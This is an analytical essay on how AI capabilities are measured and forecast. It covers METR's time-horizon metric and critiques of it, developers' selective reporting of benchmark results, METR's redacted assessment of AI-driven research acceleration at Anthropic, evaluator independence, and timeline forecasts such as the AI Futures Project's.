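A few tasks can change a model's measured horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. That range had about six tasks, mostly in cybersecurity, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had been cautious about teaching its models to hack. If so, a safety decision in training shortened the model's horizon, which is plausible but speculative.

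A few extra successes could easily change which of two rival models has the longer horizon. Suppose the 14 tasks are evenly spread between one and four hours, and all count equally. That range covers two doublings, so there are seven tasks per doubling. Solving one more task would raise the horizon by about 10%, and solving two more by about 22%. A few extra successes couldn't produce the rise from GPT-4's four minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which required successes across a much wider range of task lengths.

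The critic also claimed that METR's logistic curve almost guaranteed an exponential trend, but the replies answered this well. One commenter pointed out that the trend depends on when a new model solves another task, and the curve does not determine that timing. A METR employee fitted a deliberately crude curve instead and still got exponential growth.

Another commenter checked the critic's suspicion that the link between task length and AI success came mainly from the very short SWAA tasks. Without those tasks, the average success rate still fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points in the full set. But length explained only 51% of the variation in success, down from 83%, so it predicts difficulty less reliably than the full data suggest.

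None of this resolves the complaint about targeting. Even if every reasonable curve fitted to the data shows exponential growth, that growth may be mainly in the skills that developers train.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, three people from Epoch announced Mechanize, a company that would build training material of this kind. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, said it would develop "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to make it possible to fully automate the economy. They put the potential market at $60 trillion a year, their estimate of the world's total wages. Besiroglu, a founder of Epoch, had responded on its behalf in the FrontierMath affair three months earlier. One of Mechanize's investors was Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot.

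The reaction was hostile. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quoted Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the move nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into developers' capabilities work. An Epoch director posted, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis," according to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025).

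Critics also wondered whether Mechanize would use tests built at Epoch, and whether it would have to pay for them, but they had no evidence that it had taken any. Defenders replied that the founders had long doubted the usual arguments about AI risk, and that Epoch had never been a safety organization. Sevilla, who stayed at Epoch, said its staff held a range of views and that people who disagreed with him could still find its work useful.

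This is a fair answer to the charge of betrayal, but it doesn't resolve the conflict of interest. Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so". During that time, two people with a stake in selling training material would be working for a group that tests the resulting models. Someone who builds a hard benchmark also learns what models can't yet do and how to check whether they have done it, which is what a builder of training tasks needs to know. An Epoch interviewee similarly suggested that the creators of widely used benchmarks were probably the best people to build such tasks.

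Mechanize's founders explained their technical plan two months later in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025). They argued that training on a few narrow tasks produces skills that fail in unfamiliar settings, so developers should train on thousands of varied environments. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 math problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes per problem. They estimated that using as much computing for reinforcement learning as for a leading model's initial training would require tasks equal to about 10,000 years of human work.

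To get that many tasks, they proposed replication training, in which the model receives a detailed description of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. There is plenty of software to copy, and grading is simple because a computer can compare what the two programs do.

Agents in MirrorCode, Epoch and METR's joint benchmark, do almost the same task as in replication training. If developers adopt this kind of training, a high MirrorCode score will be good evidence that a model can copy programs but weaker evidence of its ability in the rest of software engineering. Barnett and colleagues concede that exact copying is uncommon in everyday software work, and they doubt that it would teach a model high-level management or planning outside narrow software domains.

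### Tuning the scaffold to the test

If a developer has tuned its scaffold to one test, the score should fall when someone else runs the model in a standard scaffold, and the tuned scaffold should help little on other tests. The drop can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments that it has to figure out, OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra with its own scaffold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% with the standard scaffold it uses to compare models.

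OpenAI discloses in a footnote that its harness changes two settings. It says the changes better match real-world performance and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. If that is right, 99.9% fairly describes the product's performance, while 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with its rivals. OpenAI's table puts the 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, but the footnote covers only Astra's harness, so readers can't tell from this how much Opus 5 would gain from similar changes.

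Choosing the best of several settings has a smaller effect. OpenAI reports each model's highest score across effort levels, which set how much reasoning the model is allowed. If a model is equally good at five effort levels and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Using the highest score for every model makes the comparison fairer, but only if each was tested at the same number of levels.

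### What two developers left out

Selective quotation is easier to find because readers can compare a developer's claims with what the testers published. OpenAI's Astra announcement and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on how AI is speeding up AI research, both rely on outside measurements.

| Claim | Tester | Caveat included | Caveat left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI | The exact score, 97.6% | OpenAI paid for the test and has access to part of it |
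| Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | OpenAI used its own harness | The standard harness gave 62.7% |
| Task length doubles roughly every four months | METR | The success rate is 50% (in a footnote) | The rate depends heavily on the starting year |
| Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks | METR | The same footnote | The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours | METR | The result is near the limit of METR's tasks | A time horizon is not how long a model can work |

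METR ran the measurements that Anthropic quotes. OpenAI says only that it ran GPT evaluations in its research environment or through its API, so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Epoch produced the FrontierMath score. Vellum, a software company, repeated that score on its blog and disclosed OpenAI's funding and access, which OpenAI had omitted.

OpenAI did publish some results that were bad for Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Astra scored 57.2%, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%. It was also behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, by 61.2 to 65.7. These numbers are in tables far down the page, while the opening paragraph features three tests on which Astra scored 98% or more. The announcement doesn't include a METR time horizon.

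Figures in OpenAI's footnotes can also change how large an improvement appears. In the table, Astra's score on the fresh Chrome flaws is seven times Sol's. A footnote gives a higher score for Sol, which reduces the ratio to 3.4.

The biggest problem in Anthropic's essay is that it describes the tasks models can "reliably" complete on their own but gives numbers for a 50% success rate. A footnote adds that the trend line looks the same at 80%. The slope is roughly the same, but the line is lower at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over one hour. At one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would take about 13 months to reach 12 hours.

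Anthropic also gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a horizon of about an hour and a half, while METR's original estimate was 59 minutes. The higher figure doesn't obviously help Anthropic's case, because it makes the growth from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 look slower.

The essay's forecast is better supported than its wording. Anthropic writes that AI systems could, in 2027, do tasks that take a person weeks if the trend continues. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, even the older doubling time of seven months gives about 106 hours by December 2027, or more than two and a half working weeks. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, gives 47 hours, or just over one week. But the model would still fail at tasks of these lengths half the time.

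Anthropic treats one of its own experiments in a similar way. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had Claude models suggest a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model. Anthropic warns in the essay that the human's choice had room for improvement in these moments. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Both results are needed to judge Claude's research sense, but the second appears only in a footnote.

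### When aiming at a test does no harm

Training a model to do well on a test is harmless if the model learns a real skill and people use the score only as evidence of that skill. If a model has practiced on thousands of software bugs and can now fix new ones, it has become better at fixing bugs, and it would be odd to discount its score because of the practice. Training for the test becomes a problem when a forecaster uses the score to predict something else, such as when AI will be able to run a research project.

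Fresh and private problems show whether a model has learned a skill or memorized answers, but not how far the skill extends. To measure that, testers need to check whether scores on the tasks developers train on rise together with scores on different tasks.

Cotra gives some evidence of transfer in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game to another system. Each project would take people weeks or months, and the agents did better than their time horizons would suggest.

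These examples make it hard to believe that developers have merely learned to pass METR's test. But they are also very well-specified software projects, which suit automatic grading. Agents did poorly when Epoch had them invent a new training method and when METR had them design evaluations. The evidence supports forecasts about well-specified software work much better than forecasts about choosing what to research.

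METR could make its tests harder to target by keeping the topics of some tasks secret until it retires those tasks. Developers could still train on software tasks in general, but they wouldn't know which specialties mattered most in the decisive range. However, outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work. If METR hadn't published the details, the critic couldn't have counted the 14 tasks or seen how many involved cybersecurity.

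## METR's assessment of research speed inside Anthropic

Public benchmark scores can't show how much AI is speeding up an AI company's own research, because the company uses its newest models before outsiders can test them. To try to measure this speedup at Anthropic, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

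METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up now came from using AI in research. METR warned that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI development. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

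### What Anthropic let METR see

The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they used mostly for data analysis.

According to METR's summary, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also met frequently with two researchers it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the research speed-up. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data.

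*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither tested the unreleased models itself nor asked to. METR, which is known for running its own tests, therefore worked from scores that Anthropic had produced.

### From index scores to a rate of progress

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, then divided the later rate by the earlier one, so the result doesn't depend on the size of a point. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

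METR's estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also made a broader judgment, drawing on the interviews and the other internal data. Some of the team disagreed, but most thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models contributed a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up without the newest models at 1.7, according to Infobae.

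These models also help distinguish a lasting speed-up from a single jump. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year, then rose by 19 in one year. Progress might have settled at the faster rate, or one exceptional model might have added 9 points to an ordinary year. The total gain after two years would be 38 points in the first case and 29 in the second. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Adding the later models made a lasting change more plausible, though three models in four months is a short record.

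METR dated models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, which put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Companies use models internally before launching them, so dating old models by their public launch and new ones by their first internal use would make recent progress look too fast.

Epoch's public index gives little independent support for the finding. Its trend was steady up to August 2026, with no doubling after October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored above that trend, but one model is not enough evidence to settle the question. The acceleration may be real but appear mainly in models that Epoch can't test.

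### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can also improve its models faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was growing in both periods, so it could have accelerated progress only by growing faster, and METR ruled that out.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

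If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. On this reading, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), though the calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. For AI to double the pace by itself, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.7, which is within METR's plausible range.

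In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's November estimate of the total speedup doesn't contradict that, because some of the doubling may have other causes. But METR's central figures are close enough to Anthropic's threshold, and uncertain enough, that the company may already have crossed it.

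### Why staff felt twelve times faster

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect than METR did. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

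Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI sped up 55% of the work of developing a model twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would take about half as long. If AI did that 55% instantly, the process would still be only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would take just as long as before. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

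According to Brinsa, one employee gave a specific account of how AI can speed up research. Implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so researchers skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they were testing many more ideas. This account is more informative than a poll, but we can't tell from it how many of the extra experiments were any good.

METR had criticized Anthropic's use of surveys before, in a May review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. It judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated research.

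### Doubts about the doubling

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

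As on Epoch's index, progress may seem to accelerate with the newest models only because points are easier to gain near the top of the scale. A 1.1-fold speed-up would hardly be worth reporting. The public benchmark evidence alone therefore justifies much less confidence in a doubling than METR has.

The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If Anthropic's recent pace is held fixed, its earlier pace would have to be about 36% faster to account for that drop. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Only the first explanation gives a strong reason to reduce the estimate for Anthropic.

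AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but doubts that it applies directly to complex real-world work. That doubt is reasonable, because AI agents did badly when Epoch asked them to invent a training method, and developers can train directly on checkable tasks.

METR also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, according to a German translation of its opening pages in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could speed up research more, and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects. These points are fair, but the first two are largely reasons to expect faster progress in future and do little to show that the pace had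 already doubled.

METR found no significant shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It was not confident about this, because more detailed information had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so other researchers can't check whether METR missed any.

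### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said it made redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. The findings did depend on it, and METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

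Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he wrote that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

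The argument is reasonable for a training technique that a rival could copy, but weaker for information that shows the size of the effect without revealing its cause. Nobody outside the two organizations can tell how much of the missing evidence is of each kind. McCandlish's safety and commercial reasons also support the same redactions, so the public can't tell which reason was behind a borderline redaction.

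In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

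METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The public risk report alone gave readers little reason to think so.

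### The terms of three METR reports

METR worked under different terms in each of three reports on OpenAI and Anthropic published between June and November 2026.

| METR's report | Agreement | Developer's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Standard confidentiality agreement | OpenAI had to review and approve it | No changes to METR's conclusions or tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Unpaid | Anthropic could review and edit it | METR signed off on the final text |
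| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Unpaid, with free tokens | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI had the strongest formal power, because METR had only an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential material and not change the conclusions. Anthropic used a weaker power in November, but the public lost more information because METR had seen more.

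The work on Claude Opus 5.5 was much smaller. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR warned in its summary, published in Anthropic's system card, that it had not tried to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Yet Anthropic's executive summary cited external testing as "consistent" with its finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. A hurried reader could easily mistake that for an outside check on the threshold.

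Redactions mattered less when METR had less confidential information. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the material removed from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, had no effect on its conclusions. By November 2026, METR was studying how a company improved its models, which is the knowledge a developer most wants to protect. This deeper access gave METR better evidence, but METR could publish a smaller share of that evidence.

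METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR has also received computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Refusing fees removes the most obvious incentive to please a client, but free tokens still save METR money, and no fee could replace access to an unreleased model.

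### Closer access from October

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, while the study was under way. When a developer can redact a report, METR keeps the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depend on the missing material. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also recommends ways to analyze how much AI speeds up a company's research, so METR helped develop the method for this kind of assessment as well as conducting one.

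The next day Anthropic announced better terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish without prior approval, and Anthropic could redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

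McCandlish described the November study as separate from this arrangement. The new terms would have made it harder for Anthropic to remove so much, because "information that could help a competitor" is a far broader category than customer data or model architecture. It won't be clear how narrow the new categories are in practice until a redaction is disputed.

Closer access may also lead to closer relationships between METR's evaluators and Anthropic's staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, and it compares the evaluators to inspectors stationed in large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate. Rotation limits how attached an inspector becomes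 to one bank. METR would find it hard to rotate evaluators with six people, and each replacement would have to learn how Anthropic works.

### Could a neutral body have done this?

METR's experience with its own measurements helped it make this assessment. Its staff knew how unreliable surveys about AI productivity are, why a different set of tasks can change a trend, and which unreleased models to ask about. They also noticed that Anthropic's private figures fitted "roughly two" better than "less than two". An ordinary auditor might have confirmed that Anthropic had copied its scores correctly but missed these points.

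A team of statisticians with the same access as METR but no tests of its own could probably have estimated the two growth rates as well as METR did, because the central number came from Epoch's type of index and Anthropic's scores, not from METR's tasks. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found weaknesses in METR's time horizons without running any tests of AI models. METR's advantage was in weighing the rest of the evidence, much of which the public can't see.

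Critics can argue that METR is the more dependent party, because Anthropic decides whom to invite and which requests to grant, and METR wants early access for its other work. METR could lose its neutrality without falsifying anything, by dropping a question it expects Anthropic to refuse or choosing the milder of two defensible sentences.

METR's record is evidence against the charge that it is timid. It publicly faulted Anthropic's February report, disputed the wording of the August one, and disclosed the redactions to its own report in the first paragraph. But its criticisms all imply that Anthropic had been too reassuring. METR exists to warn about dangerous AI, so it may find it easier to criticize a company for understating progress than for exaggerating it.

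Anthropic also had little to lose from this finding. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. The finding fit the public argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been calling for a slower pace because AI was helping to build AI. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the finding is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate an unwelcome one.

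METR's team does not seem to have expected this result, however. They thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on computing power. Most of them changed their minds after seeing the internal data. This makes it less likely that they just found what they expected, though the public can't judge whether the evidence should have persuaded them.

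Six weeks before METR published its study, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". METR admitted that its study did not meet this standard of transparency. Its conclusion is still more useful than Anthropic's word alone, because METR had seen the evidence and had less to gain.

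A second group could test METR's judgment without making the evidence public. It would need access to the same 100 pages and the data behind them, and it should record its own estimate before seeing METR's. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested a more forceful approach, which thezvi endorsed: that Congress subpoena Anthropic. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, but that can't replace the independent check that the company's redactions prevented.

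## Forecasts built on the groups' numbers

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before soon changed other people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had used METR's time horizons for over a year. In November 2026 it said METR's report was the biggest reason it now expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The scenario's dates came partly from extending METR's trend to the point where AI could do all of an AI company's coding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* drew heavily on METR's first time-horizon paper. FutureSearch, a company that co-wrote the forecast, later acknowledged how much both groups had relied on METR's measure.

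### From a time horizon to an automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model*. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and guess how long a horizon such a system would need.

The forecasters then adjust the trend for three possibilities. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the date forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the one before.

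To combine these effects, the model ties horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute counts better methods as additional compute, so an AI system trained with twice the compute and twice the efficiency has four times the effective compute. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

The argument that each doubling gets easier than the last is that some future AI should outperform people on tasks of any length. Its time horizon would be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point. This is a good argument, but forecasters can't use it to work out when the speed-up will start or how strong it will be. A lead author on METR's time-horizon paper warned that there is little data on this, and that one parameter, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the forecast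 arrival of the Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

As a simplified example, suppose the best 80% horizon was one hour in February 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 11 times.

| Each doubling takes | Total time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | May 2028 |
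| The same time | 44 months | October 2029 |
| 10% more time than the last | 74 months | April 2032 |
| 20% more time than the last | 129 months | Late 2036 |

After three doublings, the first three cases are less than two and a half months apart. METR's measurements are too noisy to detect a difference that small, but those cases end almost four years apart. More data from METR would narrow the range only slowly.

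### How the group revised its dates

The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The forecasters attributed the shift more to a change in how they modeled AI's effect on AI research than to new evidence. The model's median was late 2030, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, set his own at mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2085.

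Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, reported that the dates had moved earlier again. His median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. He listed METR's revised task set first among the reasons, and also cited new models. He shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because the revised tasks gave a faster trend, so part of the change in the forecast came from METR's choice of tasks.

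Another reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. METR's tasks can't test this judgment about what a horizon means, because they are all self-contained, while people who work on a project for months usually collaborate. METR's author asked whether an AI model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's feedback, and concluded that there was no right answer.

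In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader calculated that if the 80% horizon doubled every 125 days, it would reach one month in February 2029. That was only about six months sooner than another forecaster had earlier extrapolated, but that forecaster had moved his date for full automation forward by two years. On these figures, the measured trend explained about a quarter of his revision. In reply to the reader, he said he now expected AI to speed up research more and horizons to accelerate sooner.

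The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also considered how much AI speeds up coding work, which is evidence that doesn't depend on METR's horizon. The dates barely changed, though the forecasters felt somewhat more confident.

The November revision was much larger. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that makes human AI researchers obsolete, moved from about 2030 to 2027, and everyone in the group thought 2027 likely unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They wrote that if METR was right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4% chance.

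Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thought shorter timelines were right but criticized the forecasters for waiting. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that their research was speeding up, and he questioned whether a few more points on Anthropic's index should matter so much. His criticism is fair if the companies' statements were credible. Otherwise, an outside group's confirmation was a good reason to revise a forecast, although Anthropic had redacted most of METR's best evidence.

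OpenAI's figures from the same month give less support for a doubling. Its best models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's rate since late 2024 was 14 points a year, so OpenAI's was only 17% higher. The two indexes may use different tests, and OpenAI may have sped up less than Anthropic. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

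Several prominent forecasters became more alarmed in the same few weeks, but their judgments were not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, METR's Ajeya Cotra, and Paul Christiano. Christiano is married to Cotra, led the center where METR began, and now sits on OpenAI's board. Kokotajlo was reacting mainly to METR's report, so his agreement with METR's staff is not additional evidence that the report is correct.

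### Experts who forecast METR's number

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked a panel of AI experts to predict METR's measure directly. In April and May 2026, their median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours.

The experts seem to have expected a slowdown that had not yet begun. Their forecast looked reasonable given the earlier data. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour in February, and reaching 3.4 hours by December would take a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original long-run estimate. But horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. At that pace, the best model would pass 3.4 hours less than three weeks after 8 May and reach about 12 hours by the end of the year.

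The 80% horizon is a sensible thing to ask about because METR's tasks could still measure it after the best 50% horizon had become too long for them to measure. But it depends on METR's fitted curve, so a change in how METR fits that curve could make the forecast look better or worse.

The institute also builds its own test, ForecastBench, which measures how well AI models predict events. Its questions come partly from prediction markets and partly from regularly updated data such as economic statistics. Nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the answers can't have been in the models' training data.

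ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some sets of questions are harder than others, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty when it compares models tested at different times.

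The institute, too, both studies the future of AI and measures one of AI's abilities. It chooses ForecastBench's questions and scoring rule, but the answers come from elections, markets and other people's data, so it can't decide whether a forecast came true. METR has more influence over questions about its time-horizon measure, because it produces the answers.

### When the answer depends on a test that changes

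Forecasters need a resolution source, the publication that decides whether a forecast came true. A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus shows how such a source can disappear. It asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Its rules require a single system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate human conversation
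- score at least 90% on a hard test of working out what pronouns refer to
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admissions exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms of its first level within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

The last Loebner contest took place in 2019. The question can still be resolved because its rules require only a test of the same type. But someone now has to decide which tests are similar enough, and two reasonable judges could choose dates years apart.

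A forecasting question about METR's time horizon could lack a clear answer even if METR keeps publishing. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 138 minutes on METR's original tasks and 214 minutes on the revised ones, so whether it exceeded three hours depends on which tasks are used. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon exceeded 24 hours depends on how METR counts runs that break the rules. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't settle whether its horizon exceeded 20 hours.

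Question writers can fix the version of the test in advance, but METR may stop running that version. If the question writers accept any later version, forecasters must predict both AI progress and METR's decisions. The expert panel has this problem because METR introduced a second suite of tasks in November. If the institute uses that suite to settle the year-end forecast, it will score the experts on tasks that METR had not published when the experts answered.

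A good rule would name the preferred version, allow a successor only if METR had run several models on both versions, and cancel the question otherwise. This wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but forecasters would know in advance what they were predicting.

### Forecasts from inside METR

METR's staff have also forecast their own results. In an informal poll, they gave a 68% chance that a model's 50% horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which comes close to resolving the forecast but doesn't establish that the horizon exceeds 16 hours.

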